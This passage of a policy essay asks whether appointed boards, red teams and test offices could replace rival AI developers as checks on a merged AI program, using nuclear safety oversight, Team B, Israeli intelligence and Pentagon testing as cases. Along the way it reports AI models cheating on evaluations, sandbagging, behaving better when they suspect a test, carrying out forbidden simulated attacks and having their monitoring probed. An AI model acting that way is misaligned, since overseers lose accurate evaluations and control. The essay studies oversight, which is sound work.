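With only Google's models to compare, the program's managers could say that 8 percent was the best anyone could do, and the board would have no evidence to the contrary. It might even congratulate them, because Neon looks excellent compared with Flash. OpenAI's result shows that nearly all of Neon's cheating was avoidable, although it doesn't show Google how to avoid it.

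Even without a rival to compare Google with, a board could learn from the same figures that Flash's rate was far from inevitable, because Google's own models differ by almost 55 points. Some of that difference may arise because Google builds its Flash models to be fast and cheap. Shleifer suggested adjusting for visible differences between companies, and a board could similarly adjust for the size and cost of models.

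For some decisions, a board doesn't need to know whether a poor result reflects a hard problem or the builders' failure to do as well as they could. If a model that cheats in 8 percent of runs is too dangerous to manage the program's computers, the board should refuse permission even if nobody could have built a better one. Knowing what was achievable matters more when the board decides what happens next. If it knows that a rate of 0.8 percent is possible, it can send the builders back to work. Otherwise, it may eventually accept 8 percent as unavoidable.

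### Weaknesses that everyone shares

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes cybersecurity tests in which all five models from OpenAI and Anthropic tried to get around the rules. An official who compared those five could rank them, but might also conclude that some cheating is normal.

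Gray Swan's best result is so close to zero that the weakness all 20 models share can account for at most 0.8 points of any score, as far as the test measures it. A bigger worry, which the test doesn't measure, is that models may behave better when they suspect they are being tested. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated far less in the earlier experiment when one added line said that the task was part of a benchmark. If every developer's models do this, all the scores are too low, and comparing them won't reveal it. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the view that cheating on small tasks is a warning about larger ones, but a low score on small tasks doesn't prove that a model will behave well on larger ones.

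The only comparison a consolidated program could always make is with its own earlier models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that in simulated cybersecurity tests before its release, an OpenAI model carried out forbidden attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 had. Such comparisons are valuable because they show an overseer that something got worse, but they won't reveal a mistake that the organization has made in training every model in the series.

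### When opposed parties bring out the truth

Paul Milgrom and John Roberts's *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986) studies a case in which a decision maker needs information held by someone with a stake in the decision. That person can withhold facts or be vague but can't lie outright, because the decision maker can verify any statement.

A skeptical decision maker can learn a lot from a single interested party. Suppose a program knows that its model failed three of ten safety tests, but tells the board only that it failed "no more than six". The board can assume the worst that any vague answer allows, and count six failures. The program would then do better to say "no more than three", which the board would read as three, the true number. Any program with fewer than ten failures has a reason to be exact, so the board can assume that a program that refuses to answer failed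 all ten tests.

Hastings-Woodhouse's safety cases apply this reasoning, since work stops if the program can't show that the model is safe. A board could therefore learn much of what a program hides without help from rivals, but it would need to know what information the program has. If the board isn't sure which tests the program ran, silence might mean that the program is hiding a failure or that it never ran the test. The board also has to understand what the program wants and be able to check its statements.

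Milgrom and Roberts show that competition can make up for a decision maker's lack of this knowledge. This requires that, for every wrong decision that missing information might cause, at least one informed party would prefer the right decision and can produce the evidence. The decision maker can then be quite naive, because whoever suffers from an omission will point it out.

Rival developers meet these conditions only in part. Their interests are opposed when one company's product has a flaw that another's lacks, and researchers at two of xAI's rivals criticized xAI over Grok 4. But rivals seldom have inside information about one another, or any way to prove it. Their interests also stop being opposed when all their models have the same flaw, because no company then has much to gain by telling the government.

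The model also doesn't account for honest mistakes. It deals with what people know and would rather not say, so even complete disclosure wouldn't have helped with the sandbagged scores. Someone has to look for new evidence to detect that kind of error.

### Why two advocates may find more than one investigator

Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole (1999) ask in *Advocates* how to get people to do that searching. They compare a single neutral investigator, who looks for evidence on both sides of a question, with two advocates who each look for evidence on one side. Their key assumption is that the authority can't observe how hard people search and can reward them only according to the resulting decision.

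Suppose the program can expand an AI model's access to its computers, restrict it, or leave it unchanged. An investigator can look for a good reason to expand access and, separately, for a good reason to restrict it. Each search costs $10,000 and succeeds 40 percent of the time. If both succeed, the reasons cancel out and access stays the same, as it would if the investigator had found nothing.

The authority has to pay a neutral investigator for a change, because an investigator who did no work would collect any payment for leaving things unchanged. An investigator who follows one line of inquiry produces a change 40 percent of the time. Following two lines raises this to only 48 percent, because the second discovery sometimes cancels the first. To make those extra 8 percentage points worth another $10,000 of work, the authority must promise $125,000 for a change. It then pays an average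 of $60,000 for work that costs $20,000.

With two advocates, one is paid only if access expands and the other only if it shrinks. Each wins 24 percent of the time, by finding evidence when the opponent doesn't. Promising each about $42,000 for a win is enough to make both search, and the authority pays them a combined average of about $20,000 for the same evidence. If each line of inquiry had a 50 percent chance of success or better, no payment of this kind would persuade the neutral investigator to follow both.

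This is a reason to doubt that one impartial board will search as hard as two opposed teams, but it depends on the assumption about rewards. If the board's superiors can see what its staff examined, they can reward thorough work whatever the outcome. Advocates also have an obvious reason to hide evidence that helps the other side, though this does less damage when the opponent can find the same evidence independently.

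A critic appointed to argue against an AI program would be at a disadvantage. The people who want to proceed have built the model, run most of the tests and written the safety case, while the critic might have a few months and a small staff. If the critic finds damaging evidence only one time in ten when it exists, the board will usually hear only one side and may mistake the critic's silence for agreement. Rival developers are rewarded by the market for criticism, and the government doesn't have to pay for it, but they are also at a disadvantage because they can examine only the evidence they can get. An appointed critic could at least work with the same records as the builders, if the law granted access and the program complied.

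### What only an appointed body can reach

The best argument for an appointed body is that the law can give it a right of access. AISI's testers could examine GPT-6 Astra before its release and with the filters that block cyberattacks turned off. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports tests run without those filters, so its results show what the models can do rather than what an ordinary customer could get them to do. AISI and the embedded assessors have this access because developers agreed to it. A board created by law could demand it, along with the records of models that the program never intends to release.

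The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB), whose appointment system Hastings-Woodhouse would copy, has had rights of this kind since Congress created it in 1988. For decades, the Energy Department and its predecessors had built nuclear weapons with little outside scrutiny and put production ahead of safety. The accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl then led lawmakers to question whether the department could supervise itself, according to *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency.

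The board is supposed to have five members, all respected experts in nuclear safety, whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms. In 2025 it had a staff of about 110 to watch roughly 100 facilities at ten sites. Five sites have resident inspectors, who observe daily work and write weekly reports. By law, the department must give the board "prompt and unfettered access" to the facilities, people and information the board considers necessary.

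Its powers to correct what it finds are much weaker. GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2020) explains that the board can't set rules or impose penalties. It can require the secretary of energy to report on a subject and can make formal recommendations, which the secretary must answer in writing but may reject.

Within those limits, the board has caught problems that no outsider could have known about. At Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that makes plutonium parts for weapons, it found that the site's safety analysis of radioactive shipments left out possible accidents such as a truck going off a steep cliff. At a plutonium plant planned for South Carolina, the designers assumed that workers would notice a spill or fire and get out before receiving any dose. The board pointed out that the department's other plutonium plants didn't rely on that assumption. This was a yardstick comparison among plants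 with the same owner, and an AI board could make one only if its program contained more than one comparable operation.

### Order 140.1

In May 2018 the department replaced the manual that governed its dealings with the board. Officials said the manual was outdated and had blurred the line between the department, which runs and regulates the facilities, and the board, which only advises.

DNFSB's *Staff Assessment of Major Changes* lists four main changes in the new order, Order 140.1:

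- It defined "public health and safety" to cover only people beyond a site's boundaries, which left out the workers.
- It restricted information about facilities in Hazard Category 3, where the department believed that no accident could do harm outside the facility.
- It restricted access to drafts that officials hadn't approved for release, and to meetings where they were still deliberating.
- It made contractors send every request from the board to a department official, and answer only when told to.

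At a hearing that August, the board's technical director, Chris Roscetti, estimated that the order could reduce the number of facilities open to the board by about 70 percent, Defense Daily reported. Deputy Energy Secretary Dan Brouillette said in a prepared statement that the order did not hinder cooperation, and left without taking questions. *DNFSB public hearing report* (2019), by the advocacy group Nuclear Watch New Mexico, describes a pie chart of Roscetti's showing that 29 percent of facilities would remain open to the board.

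Roscetti was defending his own agency's jurisdiction, and his figure was a forecast of what the order allowed, not a count of actual refusals. But Leone (2019), in *DNFSB Locked Out of Meetings at Nuke Sites After DOE Order*, reports that the board's staff at one site were turned away from certain meetings twice in a row. GAO, which had no such stake, found in 2020 that the order restricted the board's access in ways the law did not.

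Congress had already amended the law in December 2019 to confirm the board's authority, including over worker safety. In March 2020 the board told its staff that they could inspect every defense nuclear facility regardless of hazard category, according to Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor. The department issued a replacement, Order 140.1A, that June.

The board won, but Congress took 19 months to confirm rights the board had held since 1988. OpenAI went from GPT-5 to GPT-6.2 Astra in about 15 months. An AI program that shut out its board for that long could train and use several generations of models before anyone restored the board's access.

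GAO also noticed a remaining weakness in the law, which lets the secretary deny access in some circumstances. Board officials worried that the department might interpret this too broadly. GAO recommended that the board and the department settle the matter in a written agreement, and they signed one in 2022.

### One member left

In July 2025 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board told Congress that the Department of Energy had not denied it any information in the previous six months (DNFSB 2025). By August, though, only two of the board's five seats were filled, too few for a quorum, and one of those two members' terms expired in October.

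The department's cooperation then broke down within months. In January 2026, DNFSB (2026) still reported only delays, not formal denials. On March 10, two senior department officials sent a memo to field office managers. Managers who believed a request might be outside the board's authority were to withhold the information and pass the request up for legal review. The memo argued that the board may examine only the safety standards now in force, not drafts, and that the law excludes the safety of atomic weapons from the board's work. It also said that staff must protect the department's own independence.

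The board's last remaining member, Patricia Lee, replied to the secretary in an April letter, which DNFSB (2026) published with the memo. She points out that the sentence after the exclusion for atomic weapons entitles the board to any information about them that it needs for its work. The secretary may refuse access only to individuals who lack a security clearance or don't need the information for their duties. Congress had also already rejected nearly identical arguments when it amended the law. The board seems to have the better reading, but that made little difference because the offices could withhold documents while the lawyers disagreed.

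By July the department had explicitly denied eight requests, and DNFSB (2026) called its problems with access the most significant in its history. The table gives four examples.

| What the department refused | Why the board wanted it | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| A regular call among the weapons sites about safety and operations | The sites use it to share problems and lessons | Only for the agency's own staff and contractors |
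| Weekly reports from the Y-12 weapons plant in Tennessee | To follow activities there | They discussed decisions not yet made |
| Expert reviews behind permanent exemptions from safety rules at Pantex, a weapons plant in Texas | To judge whether the exemptions were sound | Strictly internal |
| Schedules of high-hazard nuclear experiments in Nevada | To plan its oversight | Beyond the board's mission |

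Many other requests went unanswered. Some officials argued that they didn't have to respond while the board lacked a quorum. The board also had to abandon a review of the electrical testers used on nuclear weapons at Pantex, where a stray current could be extremely dangerous. The department had stopped supplying documents while it considered whether the board had authority over the subject.

The public lost access too. Exchange Monitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops* reports that the board stopped posting its inspectors' weekly reports while it worked with the department on a review of sensitive information. An overseer can have enough money and still be unable to see much. The same article notes that the White House had requested $45 million for the board, up from $42 million, but had nominated nobody to it.

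Meanwhile, the department was increasing weapons production and rewriting its safety rules. In March the board asked to see drafts of the changes and received no answer. In August the department announced that it had revised 46 directives and canceled four. In a November letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), lawmakers asked the department's inspector general to find out who had been involved and whether anyone had assessed the risks.

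In Milgrom and Roberts's model, a skeptical board would assume the worst whenever the department refused to disclose something, which would give the department a reason to open its files. But an advisory board can't penalize the department for staying silent. A board that can deny permission has more leverage, provided that its veto is effective in practice.

Five of the eight denials involved the Nevada site or experiments there. The board has no resident inspectors in Nevada and had relied on reports, databases and online meetings, which the department could cut off without telling anyone. *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) reported in late November that the board still lacked full access to the site. The board does have inspectors at Los Alamos, where it could still report a fire in June 2026 in a glove box, a sealed cabinet for handling plutonium.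 According to *Federal safety board raises concerns about glove box fire at Los Alamos* (Horwath, 2026), the board counted it as the fourth preventable fire of this kind since 2023, and most of the plant's glove boxes lacked the required automatic fire suppression. An AI board would probably do better with its own people in the building and its own copies of the program's records than with a right to ask for them.

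## Do appointed red teams and test offices find what real opponents find?

Inspectors with access to every record may still miss a mistake if they think like the builders. An authority that has merged the rival developers can assign a red team to question the builders' conclusions. But assigned critics may not believe their own criticism, and their colleagues know that.

A devil's advocate argues against a group because someone asked them to, while an authentic dissenter actually disagrees. Rival developers are mostly authentic dissenters, although they also have products to sell.

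### Assigned and authentic critics in the laboratory

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth has studied whether this difference matters. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one of her experiments, in which participants considered how much compensation to award in a case. Each participant read arguments that the researchers had scripted to look like they came from other group members. On the first ballot, two of these members agreed with the participant that the award should be low. A third, person B, either agreed too or argued for a high award. Some participants believed that B was sincere, and others knew that the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate.

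B's arguments were the same in both versions, so any difference in their effect had to come from what the participants believed about B. Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case. The researchers counted the thoughts and noted which were the participants' own and which paraphrased someone else.

An earlier comparison of this kind found that a devil's advocate mostly led people to think of more support for the view they already held, but its participants didn't know what the advocate really thought. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, therefore tested three kinds of advocate: one whose real opinion was unknown, one known to disagree with the assigned argument, and one known to agree with it. They also measured the number and quality of the solutions people produced, as well as their thoughts. An authentic dissenter did better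 than all three advocates.

The advocate who agreed with the assigned argument is the most interesting case for red team design, because that person held the same opinion as the authentic dissenter but had less effect after being given the role. An authority that appoints a real skeptic as its official skeptic may lose some of the benefit of their dissent. Nemeth told Behavioral Scientist, in *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, that you can't properly argue with someone who is pretending. She also said that a real dissenter helps even when wrong, because one challenge to a unanimous majority frees other people to think for themselves.

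Charles Schwenk's 1990 review of experiments on assigned criticism found that the practice improved decisions, which seems to support the opposite conclusion. The experiments mainly tested devil's advocacy, in which a critic attacks the proposed plan, and dialectical inquiry, in which the critic also builds a rival plan on opposite assumptions. Valacich and Schwenk's *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* summarizes past research as showing that groups performed better with either method than with expert advice without any conflict.

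The two sets of findings are compatible because Schwenk compared an assigned critic with no critic, while Nemeth compared an assigned critic with a real one. If both results carry over to AI, a consolidated program should have a red team, but that team is unlikely to stimulate as much new thinking as the rivals the program replaced.

It is hard to know how far these findings carry over. Some of the research used people with relevant experience. Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, studied fast-rising middle managers who worked on strategic planning. But managers in a laboratory haven't spent years on the plan under discussion, and they don't risk their careers by attacking it. Experts might care less than students about who makes an argument and more about its merits, or they might defend their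 own work harder than students would.

Nemeth's experiments also measure how critics affect their listeners, but not how hard critics search for evidence. Her dissenters and advocates used the same script, so neither could win by finding better evidence. In an AI program, a critic who truly expects a model to be sandbagging might spend weeks looking for proof, while someone assigned to be the critic might stop after a few standard tests.

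### Team B

The best-known attempt to give US intelligence analysts an opponent used people who believed what they argued. In August 1975 the chairman of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, wrote to President Ford to propose a "competitive analysis" of Soviet nuclear forces. The panel thought the National Intelligence Estimates, the joint judgments of the US intelligence agencies, had underestimated Soviet progress. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, put off the proposal, but his successor, George Bush, agreed to the experiment in 1976.

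According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978), three groups of outsiders, together called Team B, examined the same data as the agencies' own analysts. Two groups studied technical questions, and the third, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, studied Soviet objectives. Members of the advisory panel helped choose the outsiders. The two sides worked separately and then met three times to argue over their drafts.

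Pipes's group argued that the Soviet Union was preparing to fight and win a nuclear war, not just deter one. It thought that within ten years Soviet leaders might feel strong enough to challenge the West directly. It accused the official analysts of explaining Soviet weapons in terms of American ideas about deterrence.

The CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, by Raymond Garthoff, compares many of the group's claims with what the United States later learned.

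| Subject | What Team B argued in 1976 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Backfire bombers | The Soviet Union would have 500 by 1984 | It had 235 |
| SS-16 mobile long-range missiles | The official estimate was wrong to expect only a small program | It deployed none |
| SS-20 medium-range missiles | Upgrading them to reach the United States was a serious concern | It upgraded none |
| Mobile defenses against missiles | The Soviet Union would field them | It did not |
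| Military spending | The civilian economy wasn't holding back the buildup | Soviet leaders had just cut the rate of spending and did not raise it for nine years |

Garthoff concludes that virtually all of Team B's criticisms of the official estimate were wrong. As a former CIA analyst who had also worked on arms control talks with the Soviet Union, he had reasons to dislike Team B, but the number of bombers doesn't depend on his views. He also describes a Team B argument that no evidence could have overturned. The agencies had found no sign that the Soviet Union could detect submarines by means other than sound, and Team B took this lack of evidence as ominous.

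The official analysts had made a serious mistake of their own between 1963 and 1968, when they predicted too few Soviet missiles, partly because they assumed that the Soviet Union would not try to match the American total. By 1969 they had accepted that it wanted at least rough parity, so Team B was attacking a mistake that the agencies had largely stopped making. According to Garthoff, the estimates of the mid-1970s and later generally overstated the threat. A group picked because it thought the estimates too mild was very unlikely to notice that. Garthoff thinks the government needed a more imaginative "Team C".

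The Senate committee also criticized the selection, writing that the group's composition had "predetermined" the result. Senator Gary Hart called the exercise camouflage for a political effort to make the estimates bleaker. He pointed out that the military services already took part in the estimates and often used their right to dissent.

Two other senators defended Team B. Daniel Patrick Moynihan thought it reasonable to choose critics who disagreed with estimates that had gone wrong. He suggested that a similar exercise in 1962 might have used people who had doubted the "missile gap", an alleged Soviet lead in missiles that did not exist. Malcolm Wallop objected that the committee had refused to ask which side was right, which it needed to do to rate the two estimates. He was right that estimates should be judged by their accuracy, but Team B's have since turned out to be poor. Team B still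 has admirers. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) reprinted parts of its report, with a commentary arguing that some of the analytical habits the report criticized still distort American assessments.

Authentic disagreement was not enough in this case. In the earlier theory of advocates, two opposed advocates expose each other's omissions. Team B advocated one side, but the agency team it faced held a range of views. The agencies made this imbalance worse by sending relatively junior specialists to debate prominent outsiders. A government that appointed only people certain that its AI models were dangerous, or only people certain that they were safe, would have the same problem. Rival developers also have biases, but nobody chose them for their conclusions, and several of them may be wrong in different directions.

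The Senate committee found the two technical groups much more useful. The groups and the agencies had a real exchange of views when they met, and the committee judged that the groups had clearly made a constructive contribution. It did not check whether their answers were correct. Even so, better evidence can settle a question about missile accuracy more readily than one about a government's intentions, which people can argue about for decades.

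AI red teams have a similar advantage when they attack a system. The METR employee who spent three weeks looking for holes in Anthropic's monitoring could show its staff a working attack, and it didn't matter whether anyone thought the attacker was sincere. In the sandbagging example, a red team could prove that the test had understated the model's ability by getting the model to perform a task it had failed. Arguing only that the model *might* be hiding something would be much less convincing.

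### Israel's devil's advocate unit

Egypt and Syria launched a surprise attack on Israel in October 1973, after Israel's intelligence chiefs had persisted in believing that one was unlikely. Israeli military intelligence then set up a small unit to argue against the agency's prevailing assessments. The unit's name, Ipcha Mistabra, roughly means "on the contrary" in Aramaic.

By 2023 the prevailing view was that Israel had deterred Hamas, the group that ruled Gaza, and that Hamas wanted quiet. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* summarizes a report by Israel's Channel 12 that the unit's head challenged this view four times in one week. He sent written warnings to senior military and political decision-makers on September 21 and 26, spoke at military intelligence's annual strategic assessment on September 26, and met with the head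 of military intelligence the next day to make his case again.

He argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because events were moving against it. Israel and Saudi Arabia were getting closer to normal relations, and the Palestinian Authority, Hamas's rival, was showing signs of recovery. He challenged the right assumption less than three weeks before Hamas invaded southern Israel on October 7. But he predicted only some kind of confrontation, not an invasion, and gave no date.

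The account comes from a letter the officer wrote in December 2023, when he had good reason to present his record well. But he says the two written warnings went to a great many people, so a false claim would have been easy to expose.

The army did not change its assessment. *The secret mechanism that left the IDF asleep on Oct. 7* (Ilnai, 2026) reconstructs the last hours before the attack from interviews and accounts from officers familiar with the army's unpublished investigations. During the night, Israeli intelligence saw Hamas fighters activate SIM cards. At 3:30 a.m. the chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, held a call with his senior commanders. The general in charge of the south reported that everyone he had consulted put the chance of an attack in the coming hours at almost zero.

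Halevi had tried to be his own devil's advocate. Before the call he wrote on a sheet of paper, "Do not think this is nothing". He listed a sea landing and a tunnel raid as possible Hamas plans, but not a mass invasion. He approved another drone for the area and asked for forces at both places, though his subordinates did not fully carry out his orders. The commanders also worried that visible preparations would reveal how Israel had learned about the SIM cards, so most of their orders that night were about what not to do.

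Two weeks before the 7 October attack, the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, sent its members a letter warning that the error of 1973 could happen again (Bar 2024, *7 October*).

Authentic dissenters did no better than the appointed one. According to Lawfare, a noncommissioned officer sent her superiors three warnings over six months about Hamas exercises that simulated raids on civilian and military targets. Women who watched the border reported that Hamas was trying to knock out cameras and practicing attacks on tanks. *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024) quotes an email in which a sergeant in Unit 8200 told senior intelligence officers that Hamas had rehearsed its invasion plan and meant to carry it out. A lieutenant colonel answered the sergeant's warnings with "It sounds imaginary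 to me."

Hanauer and Connell mainly blame leaders who would not question their own assumptions. They also say that Israeli intelligence had few processes that could credibly challenge established views, even though it had a unit for that purpose. Hanauer and Connell had no official inquiry to draw on, because by September 2024 Israel's prime minister had refused to create an independent one.

The sergeant had specific evidence but a low rank. The head of the unit could address the country's leaders, but by his own account he argued from Hamas's motives and not from its training exercises. Either warning might have been more convincing if combined with the other. A former head of the unit similarly argues in The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later* that strategic warning has to combine all sources of intelligence instead of relying on selected raw reports.

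Leaders may also have discounted the unit because disagreeing was its job. A simple formula shows why this would make sense:

*odds of an attack after a warning* = *odds before it* × (*chance of a warning if an attack is coming* / *chance of a warning if none is coming*)

Suppose the leaders think there is a 1 percent chance of an attack. If a critic warns them before 80 percent of attacks but only 10 percent of the time when no attack is coming, a warning is 8 times as likely when an attack is coming, and it should raise their estimate to about 7.5 percent. A devil's advocate who writes the opposite case every time is equally likely to object whether or not an attack is coming, so the objection alone should leave their estimate at 1 percent. To learn anything from it, the leaders have to study the argument, which busy people often don't do.

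How often the Israeli unit raised false alarms is not public, so outsiders can't calculate its ratio. But even an excellent record might not have persuaded the unit's colleagues. Military intelligence sources told The Jerusalem Post that these colleagues dismissed contrary information or reinterpreted it to fit the accepted view.

The formula suggests that an AI red team should be free to report that it found nothing wrong. If it must object to every model, its objections will soon lose their value. A rival developer doesn't usually have this problem, because its staff have their own work and nobody requires them to object.

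### The Pentagon's test office

A verification office can avoid some of these difficulties because it produces test results, not just arguments. The closest long-running example is the Pentagon's office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). Congress created it in 1983, after the Senate approved the idea 91 to 5. According to the office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025), the military services were failing to test weapons adequately and Congress was not getting the information it needed. A later letter from her office (2026) cites two of the scandals behind the law, the M16 rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam and the test failures of the Sergeant York antiaircraft gun. The director reports to both the secretary of defense and Congress.

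A weapon's developer mostly tests whether the weapon meets its technical specifications. Operational tests check whether it would be useful in combat, as the Project On Government Oversight's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* explains. A radar can meet its required range and still be useless to a tired crew under attack. The services' own test organizations conduct most of these tests, while DOT&E approves their plans, watches the tests and writes its own evaluation. DOT&E is therefore not quite a verification office in the sense used here, but it is much closer to one than a board that reads a safety case.

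The Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun gave the new office, DOT&E, an early chance to prove itself. The gun's failures in earlier tests were well known, but the Army had considered them fixable and put it into production. In 1985 DOT&E oversaw the Army's trials of the gun in mock battles against aircraft and helicopters, and concluded that it did not adequately protect the troops it was meant to defend. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger canceled the program that August, after the government had spent about $1.8 billion on it.

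The earlier tests had found faulty parts. The realistic trials showed that the whole weapon didn't do its job, and they gave Weinberger a result that the Army couldn't easily explain away. An AI program would similarly need to distinguish between testing components and testing the whole system. Its developers might show that a monitor catches 99 percent of the bad behavior in a prepared set of examples. An operational test would check whether the program's ordinary staff, using that monitor on a busy day, notice when a capable model tries to get past them.

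DOT&E had no power to cancel the gun, and its authority has always depended on having enough skilled people and a secretary who wants to hear from them. On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office. The reason given in his memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), was that a review had found redundant and nonessential functions that slowed weapons delivery. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that he expected the cuts to save $300 million a year.

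The Pentagon's testing office had 126 authorized civilian posts, of which 106 were filled, and Hegseth cut them to 30. He also allowed it 15 military staff and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). Other counts of the original staff are lower, but all imply that the office lost at least half its people. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), the land warfare team went from 19 posts to 4, and the team for space and strategic weapons went from 14 to 3. By January 2026 the office was back up to 45 civilian posts.

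The number of weapon programs on its oversight list fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some programs left the list because the Pentagon had canceled or merged them, and others because officials decided oversight was no longer necessary. Even with the shorter list, the office went from about two programs per civilian post to nearly six immediately after the cuts.

Staff told GAO that they had more programs than before, programs in fields they didn't know, or both. The order also ended the office's contractor support, which cut off access to test data for about two months. The staff warned that troops were more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults. Overworked staff would be expected to say that, and GAO did not identify a weapon that had reached troops with a fault the office would otherwise have found. But the lack of examples isn't very reassuring, because such faults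 are undocumented.

The cuts also removed most of the office's senior civilian positions. According to Warren's office, GAO found that these officials had put DOT&E on a more equal footing with the military leaders of weapon programs. The agencies had a similar disadvantage in the Team B debates, where they sent junior analysts to face prominent opponents. A junior official may make an equally good technical case, but fewer generals will listen to it.

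Weapon programs can also avoid the office altogether. The Pentagon's fast track for new weapons skips many of the usual steps. Congress gave DOT&E $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to watch more of these programs, but in February 2026 only 15 of roughly 110 were on its oversight list, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The office's staff feared that the services could use the fast track to escape tests required by law. A consolidated AI program in a hurry might likewise label a model experimental to avoid its test office's review.

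Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, reports that DOT&E then removed all its public reports from its website. Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, protested that the law requires an unclassified version. The Project On Government Oversight has archived copies, but its archive can't include reports that the office never publishes. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*, former defense officials had warned about the loss of independent oversight.

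Congress responded with a law requiring the secretary to request enough money for the director to carry out the office's duties. Warren and Norcross wrote that, as of May 2026, the Pentagon had not justified the cuts or provided the analysis of their effects that Congress demanded. The head of a consolidated program, or their superior, might be able to cut the test office's budget, whereas a company can't cut its competitors' testing budgets.

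### Which step fails most often

The clearest failure in these cases is in getting mistakes corrected. The head of the Israeli unit and the sergeant both noticed that a basic assumption was weak and told the people in charge, but neither could make the army act. Being heard seems to have depended more on having powerful backers than on being right. Team B failed at noticing mistakes but got a much better hearing, with sponsors on the president's advisory panel and leaks to the newspapers. Moynihan observed in 1978 that its views had gone from heresy to respectability in Washington.

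The appointed critics had less trouble speaking up, since it was their job. Critics probably miss flaws more often than these few cases suggest. When leaders ignore a written warning, somebody can leak it after the disaster, but a flaw that no critic noticed leaves no such record.

A rival developer's advantage in correcting errors has little to do with sincerity. Its staff can build their own model differently without persuading the company that is making the mistake, so at least one developer avoids the error. The Israeli sergeant could not send troops to the border, and Pentagon testers can't equip an army with a different gun. A red team in a consolidated program would likewise have to persuade the program's leaders, unless the law gave somebody the power to stop the work.

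## Would a veto make up for the loss of rivals?

The head of Israel's devil's advocate unit could warn the country's leaders but couldn't make them act. A safety board with a veto could stop a developer's work, which rival developers can't do however many flaws they find. So a board might do better than rivals even if it noticed fewer mistakes.

### What a veto is worth

Suppose an AI program is about to give a new model wider access to its computers. There is a 5 percent chance that the model has a serious flaw, which would do 100 units of harm. Halting a sound model needlessly costs 2 units. A checker detects some share *d* of serious flaws and raises a false alarm over 10 percent of sound models. The program heeds a share *h* of the checker's warnings by halting. The expected loss is

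5 × (1 − *h* · *d*) + 0.19 × *h*

The first term is the harm from flaws that get through. The second is the loss from needless halts. It assumes that 95 percent of models are sound, that 10 percent of those set off a false alarm, and that each halt counts as a loss of 2. The figures are invented, and the table treats the rivals as a single checker.

| Arrangement | Flaws stopped | Loss from missed flaws | Loss from needless halts | Total |
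|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0% | 5.00 | 0 | 5.0 |
| Board detects 70%, program heeds half its warnings | 35% | 3.25 | 0.095 | 3.3 |
| Rivals detect 90%, program heeds half their warnings | 45% | 2.75 | 0.095 | 2.8 |
| Board detects 70% and has a veto | 70% | 1.50 | 0.19 | 1.7 |

Rivals do better than a board that can only advise, but a board with a veto does better than rivals, even though it spots fewer flaws. Even rivals who spotted every flaw would leave an expected loss of 2.6 if the program ignored half their warnings.

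If the companies didn't merge, though, a government could give a board a veto over all of them and let it act on competitors' warnings as well as its own. If the board and the rivals missed flaws independently, only 3 percent of flaws would get past both, and the expected loss would fall to about 0.5, even with nearly twice as many false alarms.

### When rivals do better

Changing one assumption at a time shows how far each would have to move before the rivals overtook the board with a veto.

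| Assumption | Starting value | Rivals do better if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Share of rivals' warnings that the program heeds | 50% | above 77% |
| Share of flaws that the board detects | 70% | below 47% |
| Share of the board's vetoes that hold | 100% | below 65% |
| Cost of a needless halt | 2 | above 26 |
| Chance of a serious flaw | 5% | below 0.4% |

The board's detection rate is probably the most doubtful of these. In the earlier example of shared blind spots, a board that caught 70 percent of all flaws caught only about 42 percent of those the builders had missed, which are the ones that matter here. At that rate, its expected loss would rise to 3.1, worse than the rivals' 2.8. But rivals have blind spots too, and if their errors were just as correlated with the builders', they would catch about 72 percent of these flaws and their loss would be 3.3, putting the board narrowly ahead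 again.

The comparison also depends on whether the company releases the model. Rivals would find almost none of the flaws in a model used only internally, so even a mediocre board with a veto would be a far better check on it.

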